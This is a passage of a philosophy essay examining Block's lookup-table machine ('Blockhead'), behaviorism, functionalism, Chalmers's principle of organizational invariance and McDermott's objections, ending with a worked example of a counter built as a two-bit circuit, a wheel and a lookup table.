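# Lookup tables that behave like minds, and what they show about internal organization

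## Behavior, internal organization and the level at which two systems count as the same

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether two systems that would behave alike in every possible circumstance must also be alike mentally. The question is hardest when their inner workings differ. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a case. Suppose an interrogator spends an hour at a teletype, trading typed sentences with Block's Aunt Bertha in another room. She reads each sentence, recalls what she has already said, thinks, and types a reply. Now suppose a machine takes her place. Its programmers have used a psychological theory of Bertha to work out what she would type at every point of every conversation that fits into an hour, and they have recorded the results. The machine searches the recordings for the conversation so far and prints the next line. In any conversation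 of up to an hour, it would reply exactly as Bertha would.

Bertha and the machine are behavioral twins, meaning that they have the same input-output dispositions but different internal mechanisms. A system's input-output dispositions are what it would output for each possible sequence of inputs, including sequences it never receives. A lookup table is a machine that stores one output for each whole history of inputs and finds it by search. People often call the one Block designed Blockhead.

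### Dispositions and capacities

A disposition is a fact about what something would do. A glass that nobody ever drops is brittle all the same. Block specifies a behavioral disposition, to a first approximation, by a set of conditionals, which may be infinite:

- If input i₁ obtains, the system emits output o₁.
- If input i₂ obtains, the system emits output o₂.

Comparing the behavior of two systems means comparing their responses to every possible input. When Ned Block formulates the best behaviorist definition of conversational intelligence he can find, he therefore asks for sensible responses to a sequence of verbal stimuli "whatever they may be". A system that could handle only the questions the interrogator happened to ask would not qualify. In a conversation, the inputs have to be whole sequences, because a sensible answer to "Why?" depends on what came before it.

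A capacity needs a conditional that mentions an internal state as well as an input, of the form "if state sₐ and input iₐ obtain, the system emits output oₐ." If Bertha is given curare, which paralyzes the muscles, she types nothing. She has lost the disposition to reply but kept the capacity, because she would reply if her muscles worked. The same goes for an intelligent person who plays stupid out of self-interest. In a machine, the relevant internal state may just be having intact fuses.

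Block admits that this is rough. He doubts that crediting a system with a capacity commits anyone to an infinite list of specific conditionals. The claim is usually vaguer than that, but it can't leave the internal conditions entirely open. For example, surgeons in some possible world have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but it doesn't follow that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children.

Block moves from dispositions to capacities as a concession to the behaviorist, whose definition would otherwise fail for paralyzed people and good actors. The concession is small because the internal states in these conditionals determine only whether the system can reply, and leave open how it arrives at a reply. So Bertha with working muscles and the machine with working fuses have the same conversational capacities.

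### From behaviorism to functionalism

Logical behaviorists held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as some statement about how that person is disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example "Henry has a toothache", which on this view means roughly that Henry will tend to moan and hold his jaw unless something interferes. Such translations appealed to behaviorists largely because they mention nothing that only Henry could observe.

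The trouble with defining mental states by behavior is that a mental state rarely produces behavior by itself. Someone who wants an ice cream cone won't take the one in front of her if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Block credits this objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Hilary Putnam raised a related objection by imagining a community of perfect actors who feel pain but, as a matter of law, never show it. One can also imagine perfect pretenders who show pain but feel none.

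Functionalists kept the dispositional form of behaviorist accounts but added other mental states to it. According to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), they replaced the behaviorist's "sensory inputs" with "sensory inputs and mental states", and "dispositions to act" with "dispositions to act and have certain mental states". On a simple version, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause anxiety, wincing and the belief that something is wrong with the body. Different materials may play this role, such as neurons in a human being and silicon in a Martian.

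Putnam and other early functionalists expressed such roles with a state table, a list giving the next state and the output for each pair of current state and input. Block illustrates the idea with a vending machine that sells Cokes for ten cents:

| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to state 2 | Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

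State 2 amounts to holding five cents' credit, but the table identifies it only by what leads into it and what follows from it. A behaviorist could describe the same vending machine without mentioning states, by listing what each run of coins brings: a first nickel brings nothing, a second brings a Coke, a dime after a single nickel brings a Coke and a nickel in change, and so on. Both descriptions specify the same input-output dispositions. The functionalist also requires that the machine really have two states, related to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes as the table lists, and that it would follow the table whichever state it were in.

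Functionalism was meant to be stricter than behaviorism. For a behaviorist, a system has a desire if the right conditionals link its inputs to its outputs. A functionalist also requires internal states with the right causal relations, so some possible systems have minds by the behaviorist's standard but not by the functionalist's. Functionalists accused behaviorists of crediting minds to mindless things, a mistake Block calls liberalism. Block also notes in passing that functionalism can be the more permissive view, since Putnam's silent sufferers lack the pain dispositions that a behaviorist requires, but a functionalist can still grant them pain.

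Block uses the term "chauvinism" for the opposite mistake, denying minds to things that have them, and he guards against it with a story about Martians. They write for our journals and we enjoy their movies. Psychologists on both sides then discover that Martian and human minds differ as if two design teams had made opposite choices, one using more memory to reduce computation and the other using more computation to reduce memory. Block thinks it would be crude prejudice to conclude that Martians don't think. Yet he denies that the machine that searches recorded conversations thinks, even though it also uses more memory to reduce computation, taken to the limit. A difference in mechanism alone therefore doesn't show that a system lacks a mind. Anyone who wants to say that the Martians think and the lookup table doesn't has to identify which difference in mechanism matters.

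### Functional organization and grain

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the functionalist's idea of inner likeness an exact form. A functional organization is the pattern in which a system's parts, inputs and outputs causally depend on one another, whatever the parts are made of. To specify one, Chalmers lists a number of abstract components, gives each component a number of possible states, and then states the dependencies. Each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs:

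next state of component k = fₖ(previous states of all components, inputs)

The outputs likewise depend on the previous states of the components. The specification leaves out what the components are. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among the parts match those in the specification. A silicon system might in principle realize the organization a brain has at the level of its neurons.

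A brain has many functional organizations at once. Which one a researcher describes depends on how finely they divide the brain into parts and how finely they divide the states of each part. Together, these two choices are the grain of the description. Chalmers suggests that at a coarse grain, the two hemispheres probably realize a simple two-component organization. At a much finer grain, the components are neurons. Two brains could match as pairs of hemispheres but differ neuron by neuron, so the claim that two systems have "the same functional organization" is incomplete unless it specifies a grain.

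Under the coarsest standard, two systems count as the same if their input-output dispositions agree, whatever their parts. Bertha and her machine meet this standard, which is called coarse dispositional equivalence. The debate is about whether meeting it is enough for two systems to be mentally alike and, if it isn't, what similarity of organization is also needed and at what level of detail.

Both sides need the coarse standard somewhere. In a note to *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls two organisms behaviorally equivalent if they give the same output for any input or sequence of inputs. They are strongly equivalent, relative to a science such as psychology, if the same combination of processes also connects their inputs to their outputs. But two processes count as the same here if they are themselves behaviorally equivalent. Similarly, Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing a neuron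 with a chip, and requires only that the chip have the right input-output function, whatever happens inside it. So a philosopher who rejects coarse dispositional equivalence for whole persons will usually accept it for some of their parts, and has to explain why it is enough for those parts but not for the whole.

### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers uses these notions to propose a law about consciousness, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time in question. Otherwise, his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization, even though the twin doesn't share his experiences. Chalmers calls systems that meet both conditions functional isomorphs.

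Chalmers claims that the principle of organizational invariance holds by natural necessity, meaning that the laws of nature in our world rule out an isomorph that feels nothing. Such an isomorph may still be logically possible, just as it is logically possible for gravity to follow another law.

In his first argument, Chalmers asks the reader to suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience, and then to imagine turning the person into the isomorph one neuron at a time. Consciousness might vanish at a single replacement, which would be a brute discontinuity unlike anything in the known fundamental laws. Or it might fade, in which case a man partway through the series could be at a basketball game, exclaiming about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only tepid pink. He would be rational, with judgment that works as well as anyone's, yet wrong about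 nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes much less plausible than experience staying the same throughout. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. One could accept that the spectator is mistaken and still hold that the isomorph has no experience.

The argument applies only when each step in the series preserves the organization. It extends to a population of people who each play the part of one neuron. Chalmers thinks it even extends to a single clerk who does all the work and keeps written records of the state of every component, as long as the states still depend on one another in the same way. It does not cover a series that begins with Bertha's brain and ends with a list of recorded conversations, because the pattern of dependence at the level of neurons would have to change along the way.

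According to Chalmers, the relevant level for comparing two systems is one "fine enough to determine a system's behavioral dispositions". For the brain, he expects the neural level to suffice, though a coarser one might also do. A description of the brain as two hemispheres with a few states each would presumably be too coarse, since it can't determine what a person would say to every question. This criterion gives a reason to stop at some level coarser than atoms. It also ties the level to behavior, and it can be read either as accepting any description that determines behavior or as requiring one that follows the system's own working parts.

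The choice of grain matters because the principle applies only to systems with the same organization. When Chalmers discusses John Searle's suggestion that silicon implants might slowly paralyze the patient, he notes that the principle doesn't cover a replacement that fails to duplicate the organization. The principle therefore implies that the lookup table has Bertha's experiences if it shares her organization at the relevant grain, but otherwise doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

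### Intelligence, cognition and consciousness

Block uses his machine to defend what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behavior and yet one be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

Cognition, which includes beliefs, desires and reasoning, is close to intelligence in Block's sense. Block finds it plausible that being intelligent consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. If so, a good argument that the lookup table isn't intelligent is also an argument that it lacks a working set of beliefs and desires.

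Qualia are the felt qualities of conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red or to have a headache. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that they are separable from cognition. In his example, one of two identical twins is fitted at birth with lenses that swap red and green. As adults the twins may be functionally equivalent, yet grass may look to one the color that fire hydrants look to the other. Block can't construct a parallel case for belief. If one person believes that p is true and q false, and another believes the reverse, it seems there must be some circumstance in which they would behave differently. He is therefore willing to say that a system in which little men carry out every operation of human psychology remembers things, but he doubts that it feels anything.

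Chalmers ties the two more closely together. His spectator is implausible because it would be a rational being that is massively wrong about its own experience. The argument requires a subject who makes judgments, and Chalmers concedes that false reports are less troubling when a system has no experience at all, since "there is nobody in there to be wrong". A lookup table without beliefs that printed "I see bright red" would not be mistaken about anything.

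In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers applies invariance to mentality in general. He holds that systems with the same organization have the same mental properties, but leaves open that very different organizations could also support minds. Block's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the table lacks Bertha's intelligence. Concluding that the table feels nothing requires a further premise, such as that nothing can have experiences unless it can also think. That premise is disputable, since a creature might feel pain without being able to reason about anything. To use the table against Chalmers, a critic has to show both that it counts as Bertha's isomorph under the clause about grain and that it lacks her experiences.

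## Block's machine and what it proves

Whether the lookup table shares any of Bertha's organization depends on what happens inside it between one typed sentence and the next. Block builds the table from strings, which are sequences of sentences. A string is typable if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. English has finitely many words and typists have limited speed, so the set of typable strings is enormous but finite.

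Some typable strings read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense, and Block calls these sensible. Suppose the two parties take turns, one sentence each, and the interrogator starts. A string is then sensible if every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. The interrogator's sentences don't have to be reasonable, and the standard for replies is loose. If the interrogator begins with "Let's see you talk nonsense," nonsense is a sensible reply. In principle, a large and clever team with a very large grant could list every sensible string and record the list on tape. A simple machine then conducts the conversation:

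1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. The machine never works out what a sentence means. It only compares sequences of characters.

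Block also describes a tree-searching version. For each sentence the interrogator might open with, the programmers write one reply. Below each reply they list every sentence the interrogator might type next, write one reply to each of those, and continue this way to the end of the hour. The machine follows the branch that matches what the interrogator types. Strings with the same opening share one copy of it, so the tree takes up far less space than the list. The programmers will write more convincing replies if they imagine a particular person, such as Aunt Bertha. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block's later restatement, renames her Aunt Bubbles. When the judge types "Explain general relativity," she suggests asking her nephew, the professor. When the judge types a row of x's and y's, she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

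In the tree, the interrogator's sentences determine the machine's replies. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a table can therefore be indexed by the interrogator's sentences alone. In his example, the interrogator says "It's so sunny today" and then "Yes, I lied", and the table's entry for that sequence is "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The entry makes sense because the machine always answers the first remark by saying that the forecast was for rain. McDermott adds that the table has to store pauses as well as words. Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and an interrogator would soon notice if the machine didn't.

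If the programmers make up a personality, their machine converses sensibly but isn't the behavioral twin of any real person. Block admits that this isn't quite what he promised to show. If the programmers instead have a theory of Bertha from which they can derive her replies, they can build a machine that is her behavioral twin.

McDermott traces the first mention of a table-lookup program to John McCarthy in 1956, and cites McCarthy and Claude Shannon's view, from the same year, that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses. Block sketched an early version of his machine in 1978, and Stephen White later came up with the machine independently. The name "Blockhead" comes from Frank Jackson.

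### From typed sentences to all sensation

A table of typed sentences is relevant only to claims about conversation. To extend his argument to intelligence in general, Block needs a robot, controlled by a lookup table, that acts as a person would in every situation. For the table to be finite, the number of possible sequences of sensory stimulation in a given time must be finite too.

Block offers an empirical reason and a conceptual one. The empirical reason is that rounding every stimulus finely enough would make no difference to a person. An imaginary surface over all the sense organs could, for example, turn a value of .111… into .11. If the rounding is fine enough, neither the brain nor behavior changes, so one can treat the rounded values as the stimuli. Block has heard that physics supports a similar conclusion for any system with inputs and outputs, because no physical system could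 amplify infinitely small differences, but he says he doesn't know enough physics to pursue it.

He relies more on the conceptual reason. Suppose Martian eyes work like movie cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians otherwise resemble us, their eyes are no reason to deny that they are intelligent. But a picture with n dots can take only 2ⁿ forms, and a series of k such pictures only 2ⁿᵏ. An intelligent being could therefore have a finite number of possible stimulus histories, and programmers could in principle list them all, with a bodily response for each.

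McDermott doubts that anyone has specified this larger table well enough to conceive of it. The machine might need to comment on a jet passing overhead or predict an opponent's moves in ping-pong, so its programmers might end up enumerating the positions and momenta of every atom within a light-hour. If they instead list all mathematically possible stimuli, almost all of them are noise. This worry seems weaker than the one about size. The table has to record what Bertha would do under each pattern of stimulation, whatever caused it, so the programmers could fill it in from a theory of Bertha without modeling jets. Most entries would describe her reactions to noise, but those reactions are also part of her input-output dispositions.

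### The argument, premise by premise

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in 1950, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with another one. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The definition that Block attacks, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli, is a version of this test that doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. He argues as follows:

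1. If the definition is right, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup table has this capacity.
3. The lookup table is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the definition is wrong.

The argument for psychologism, the doctrine that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, needs two further premises. The first is that Bertha is intelligent and has the same input-output dispositions and capacities as the table. The second is that they differ in intelligence because they process information differently, rather than because of something else, such as their histories.

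With those additions, the argument applies to more than Turing's definition. Block credits White with pointing out that many philosophers who reject behaviorism still hold that there is no mental difference without a behavioral one. In the later essay, Block says that the machine refutes this weaker view too. The same goes for input-output functionalism, the view that systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties, whatever lies between input and output. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar call the machine a "decisive refutation" of the Turing-test definition. They say it also threatens Daniel Dennett's and Donald Davidson's accounts of belief and desire, which closely tie what a creature believes to how an observer could best make sense of its behavior.

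Philosophers had already rejected behaviorism, but the familiar counterexamples didn't show that behavior is insufficient for intelligence. Paralyzed people and Putnam's perfect actors, who feel pain and never show it, have mental states without the usual behavior, which proves only that the behavior isn't necessary. To prove that it isn't sufficient, a critic needs the behavior without the mental state. That is easy with pain, because someone who feels none but desperately wants to seem in pain can behave accordingly. Block argues that this doesn't work for intelligence. However much a being with no intelligence wanted to seem intelligent, it couldn't do so in every possible conversation, because pretending that well would require thinking. A behaviorist could therefore accept all the older objections and still say that the capacity for the right behavior guarantees intelligence, and Turing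 himself claimed only a sufficient condition.

The table fills the gap because it works without a desire to pretend or any other mental state. Block compares it with people who recite words they don't understand, such as an English speaker who has memorized replies in Chinese, or a mnemonist performing lines that a team of philosophers wrote for him. These people display an intelligence that isn't theirs, but they aren't counterexamples to the definition, because someone who memorizes lines to impress an audience has at least some thoughts.

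### Why the Martians still count as intelligent

Psychologism might seem to imply that the Martians aren't intelligent, since their minds work differently from ours. Block illustrates this kind of difference with a choice an engineer could face in building a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. The machine could reason directly with the sentences, using complicated rules. Or it could first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit, which simplifies the rules but adds a translation step.

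Such differences don't count against the Martians, because psychologism is only the negative claim that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligence, however good the resulting behavior. It doesn't follow that intelligent beings must all share some kind of processing. Block compares his position to rejecting a definition of life that includes paper clips, which one can do without having a better definition.

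However, the argument is of little help with systems between Bertha and the table. Block says that the table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. He doesn't think that unintelligent imitators must share a mechanism, since he suspects that a machine simulating a person's particles or neurons would also lack intelligence. According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block favors a positive account in which intelligence is some computational property that science has to identify. That account would exclude the table, but many other accounts would too.

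Denying that Block's machine is intelligent is also consistent with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Block's argument, if sound, shows that matching an intelligent system at the coarsest grain, that of overall behavior, isn't enough for intelligence. The principle concerns systems that match at a finer grain.

### A table too large and too short

No one could build the machine. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense, and he allows a hundred sentences for an hour of conversation. The number of strings is then

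(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller. Its programmers choose one reply at each turn, so only the interrogator's fifty sentences vary, and the same assumptions give (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete conversations.

Both figures are too low because interrogators don't have to make sense. McDermott allows the judge 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of 10,000 common words, and estimates about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. Over fifty exchanges, the total exceeds 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is lower than his own figures imply.) He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus), so the replies to the judge's first message wouldn't fit even at one cubic Planck length each.

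Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence and so has to hold in every possible case. In the later essay, he says that if the definition were correct, even a universe with very different physics would contain no unintelligent machines that pass the test, just as it would contain no married bachelors.

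A defender could say instead that the definition is a law of human psychology. Block answers that the limits on the table come from physics, such as the speed of light and how finely matter can be divided. Gravity could have obeyed an inverse cube law, and matter could have been infinitely divisible, without any change in human psychology. If the table exists in a world where people think exactly as they do here, the definition isn't a law of psychology. In 1981 Block speculates that our own universe might allow the machine, with its tapes in a space the size of a human head and creatures the size of electrons doing the recording. In the later essay he calls it logically but not physically possible.

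The reply works if the test is meant as a definition, but it does little to settle whether a real machine that passes the test is intelligent. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing never meant to define thinking. They say he claimed only that in the actual world a machine that does well in the test thinks, so a table that couldn't actually exist doesn't count against this claim. The opening of Turing's paper supports them, since he declines to define "think" and asks a different question instead.

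Chalmers claims that his principle holds by natural necessity, which raises a similar difficulty. A machine that the laws of nature forbid isn't a direct counterexample to a proposed law of nature. A critic could adapt Block's reasoning and suppose that the laws limiting storage change while the laws connecting organization with experience stay fixed. But the critic would then have to defend the assumption that the first set of laws can change without the second.

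Block also suggests ways to shrink the table. The programmers could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, or imitate someone who rambles and doesn't listen. They could also combine a small number of trees with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. McDermott objects that a program with such devices is no longer an exhaustive table. If the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and the program stores the name to use later in any conversation, this one device replaces a vast number of branches. He also sees no evidence that a few such devices would make the table small enough while leaving it as simple as Block says it is. Block's argument doesn't support the engineering prediction that a modest collection of tricks would pass the test. Dennett has proposed adding to the definition a condition that the system avoid exponential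 growth in its search. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it accepts psychologism.

The table also has a time limit, so one built for an hour-long conversation fails after an hour, whereas Bertha could keep talking. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no one could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Even if medicine ended death from natural causes, accidents would still kill people eventually, and programmers could make the table last as long as the median person.

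The objection is stronger if it concerns what people could do without their incidental limitations. Linguists often say that people can understand sentences of any length, and that only distraction, fatigue and limited memory stop them in practice. Bertha may be able to converse indefinitely in the same sense, but the table can't, because its entries run out. Block accepts this difference but denies that a behaviorist can use it. To describe what Bertha would do with unlimited memory and steady motivation, a behaviorist would have to distinguish her language mechanisms from her memory and motives, and behaviorism rules out describing such internal parts. Functionalism allows it, so Block's reply leaves functionalists free to cite this difference between Bertha and the table.

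Block also tries to show that the machine could pass the unlimited test without any idealization. If human memory can hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could write circular strings that return to their beginning after, say, a thousand years. The machine could then go on forever, and no human interrogator would remember enough to notice the repetition. Writing such loops would take much more ingenuity than writing ordinary strings. The looped machine also differs from the original because a place in the loop recurs, so it no longer corresponds to a single history of inputs. Block doesn't discuss this difference, which makes the machine resemble a state table even though its behavior still comes entirely from stored sentences.

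Block also describes a variant in which programmers keep adding to the tape during the conversation. They never see the interrogator's sentences, so the machine still produces the responses. In the old fake automaton, by contrast, a person hidden inside listened to the questions.

### Whose intelligence does the table display?

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation and deserves the credit for it.

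Block does not think this rules out intelligence in all computers, even though people program every one of them. He argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to produce it. Such a machine could give replies that nobody had thought of beforehand. McDermott agrees and notes that a program can play a game far better than the person who wrote it.

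Block uses a chess story to show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for such cases. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues in this way. His moves are brilliant in both games, but he read about the method in a comic book. Once we know how he does it, his play no longer counts as evidence of his intelligence.

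The story shows that performance can mislead, but not that something relaying another's moves has no mind, since Jones obviously has one. Block seems aware of this limitation. In a note, he warns against attributing the table's lack of intelligence to its replies being echoes. An identical table produced by a cosmic accident, with nobody's intelligence to echo, would be just as unintelligent. He says what matters is that its information processing is "of the most elementary sort".

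This note also secures the step from the table's lack of intelligence to psychologism. If the table lacked intelligence because it depended on its programmers, the relevant fact would be where its replies came from, not how it processes input. The accidental table rules out that explanation. It also removes much of the support for premise 3, because the argument can no longer rely on the pun, Jones or the programmers. It now rests on the judgment that searching a list, however long, is too simple to be thinking. Block has no theory of richness to support that judgment, and the 1981 paper offers little to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

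Block isn't sure what he would say if psychologists discovered that people search stored strings too. If "intelligence" refers to whatever process goes on in human beings, he would have to admit that the table is intelligent, much as an atheist who turned out to be God would have to admit that God exists. But these hypothetical admissions give neither of them a reason to change his mind now. In a note, Block leans toward a firmer view, that string-searching falls below a minimum that anything has to meet to count as intelligent.

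In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes as Block does. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviorism, and borrows Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that another person whispers to him. An observer who knew about the whispering wouldn't treat the lines as the suitor's own contribution to the conversation.

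The comparison is apt for the table that programmers wrote, but nobody supplies the accidental table's words. It still responds to every possible input as Bertha would. If "behavior" means input-output dispositions, Ben-Yami has no behavioral difference to point to. He could define behavior more broadly, so that what someone does in speaking depends on where the words come from. Behavior would then include facts about causes, and two systems with the same input-output dispositions could behave differently. Input-output functionalists couldn't use that version of behaviorism.

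Another way to find a behavioral difference is to look for questions that a fixed table can't answer. Ben-Yami (1993), in *A note on the Chinese room*, raised this problem for John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules without understanding a word. Ben-Yami argued that fixed rules can't produce the right answer to "What is the time?", and that any way of adding that ability would also add understanding. Block discusses a related complaint, that a table written last year can't comment on this year's news. He replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. A clock is a harder case, because Bertha can look at one. But a table for a whole robot would include the sight of the clock face among its inputs and list a different reply for each position of the hands. It is hard to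 see why adding those entries would give the table understanding if the others didn't.

### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott disputes premise 3. Almost everyone who hears the argument agrees that the table isn't intelligent, but he thinks they are making a mistake. They imagine the search routine as a little clerk and notice that the clerk understands nothing. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for instance, compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up. But no part of a computer has to understand what the whole computer understands, so McDermott thinks a person should be compared with the whole table.

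His positive argument assumes that cognitive science could one day produce a computational model of Bertha that has her beliefs and intentions. He leaves conscious experience out of the assumption. The model runs in a loop. It reads a message, works out a response using its store of beliefs, updates the store, and returns to the start. McDermott then transforms the program in steps that never change its behavior:

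1. He adds a timer, so that the loop has to end within the hour.
2. After the first message arrives, he inserts a separate branch for each message that the judge could have typed.
3. Within each branch, the message and the store of beliefs are both known, so he computes the response and the updated store in advance and replaces the computation with an instruction to print the response.
4. He does the same for the second message within each branch, then for the third, until the hour runs out in every branch.
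5. He gathers the branches into one long list of tests on what the judge has typed so far.

McDermott describes a series of changes that turns the original model into the lookup table. Optimizing compilers make similar changes on a small scale to speed up ordinary software. He uses one belief as an example. The original model knows that Bertha's husband is called Herb and consults that belief when the judge asks about him. In the final table, "Herb" appears in an immense number of entries and the belief store is gone. McDermott sees no plausible point in the series where the program would lose whatever mental states it began with, and he concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

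The proof shows that input-output dispositions survive every step, but not that mental states do. After five rounds of transformation, the program answers the first five messages from storage, then runs the original model with a store of beliefs that already includes those exchanges. Each round moves one more turn of every conversation from computation to retrieval. A critic can therefore say that the program after five rounds thinks only from the sixth message on, and that the final table never thinks. Each round removes some of the program's organization, unlike the steps in Chalmers's series of neuron replacements, which all preserve it.

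A second difficulty comes from McDermott's own rules. He excludes a table that actors compiled by playing out every conversation, because it would only transmit the actors' mental states after a delay. He defends the rule with another gradual series. If actors record answers one message ahead of the judge, the judge is plainly talking to the actors. The same is true if they stay two or three messages ahead, and he sees no reason for this to change when they finish the whole tree beforehand. But step 3 of his transformation computes the model's response to each message with a full set of beliefs, which is the same as running the model on every possible conversation and saving what it types. McDermott calls the transformations mindless, but he also assumes that the model has mental states when it runs, so its table would be a recording as well. He could answer that a recording of thought may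 itself think, but then the actors' table would qualify too, and he would have to drop his rule.

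## Three machines with the same behavior

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance applies to two systems only if their organization matches at a grain fine enough to determine behavior. Whether it applies to the lookup table at the end of McDermott's series of programs depends on what that requirement means.

Someone could take it as a requirement about dispositions. On this dispositional reading, any description that gets the behavior right is fine enough, so two systems match if they have the same input-output dispositions. Bertha and her lookup table then match, and the principle implies that the table has her experiences.

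One can also read it as a requirement about organization. Two systems then match if they share a pattern of parts and dependencies, and the clause about behavior only determines how finely to divide them. The table's pattern, in which a device compares a transcript with stored lines, is nothing like the pattern among Bertha's neurons. She and the table therefore don't match at the level of neurons, and the principle doesn't apply to them.

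Chalmers almost certainly intends the organizational reading. His clause is about the level at which one describes a system's components, and a match in dispositions wouldn't require any components. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he says the level has to be fine enough to determine "the causation of behavior", not just the behavior. He also declines there to base the case for artificial minds on the Turing test, partly because systems like Block's lookup tables might behave correctly without having minds.

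But a system has many levels of organization that determine its behavior. If a description of Bertha's neurons determines behavior, so does a description of the molecules in them. Chalmers expects that a description coarser than neurons might too, though he doesn't say how much coarser. If Bertha and the table share some very coarse organization that still determines behavior, they also match on the organizational reading. Nobody can check this for a brain, but a small device can be checked completely.

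### A counter built three ways

The device receives a 0 or a 1 at each step. It outputs 1 if the number of 1s it has received so far is divisible by four, and 0 otherwise. If it receives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, it outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. If it then receives a 0, it outputs 1, because the number of 1s is still four. If the very first input is 0, it also outputs 1, because zero is divisible by four.

The first machine, the two-bit counter, has two parts, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1. Both start at 0. When an input x arrives, the parts change by these rules:

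a' = a XOR x

b' = b XOR (a AND x)

The primes mark the new values. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1, and AND gives 1 when both are. So a flips whenever a 1 arrives, and b flips whenever a 1 arrives while a is 1. This is counting in binary, with a as the units digit and b as the twos digit. The machine outputs 1 if both new values are 0.

The second machine is a wheel that can stop in four positions. It has a single four-valued state with no separate parts to hold the digits. Each 1 gives it a quarter turn, and each 0 leaves it where it is. Its state table has eight rows:

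| Position | Input | Next position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third machine is a lookup table for up to ten inputs. It stores one output for every sequence of one to ten symbols, which makes

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 entries.

Of these, 527 hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. The machine also needs a transcript of the inputs it has received so that it can find the right entry. Ten cells are enough, each of which is blank or holds a 0 or a 1. When an input arrives, the machine writes it in the first blank cell, searches for the entry whose sequence matches the transcript, and outputs the value stored there.

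An engineer could fill in the entries without understanding the task by running the wheel through all 1,024 sequences of ten inputs and copying down its outputs. This procedure unfolds the wheel's automaton into a tree. The root is the starting state, and each state has one branch for each possible input. When two sequences bring the wheel to the same position, the tree has a separate node for each. The wheel's four positions become 2,047 nodes, including the root, and the lookup table keeps only the output at each node.

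For the first ten inputs, the three machines are behavioral twins. They differ in how each arrives at its output.

### Grouping histories into states

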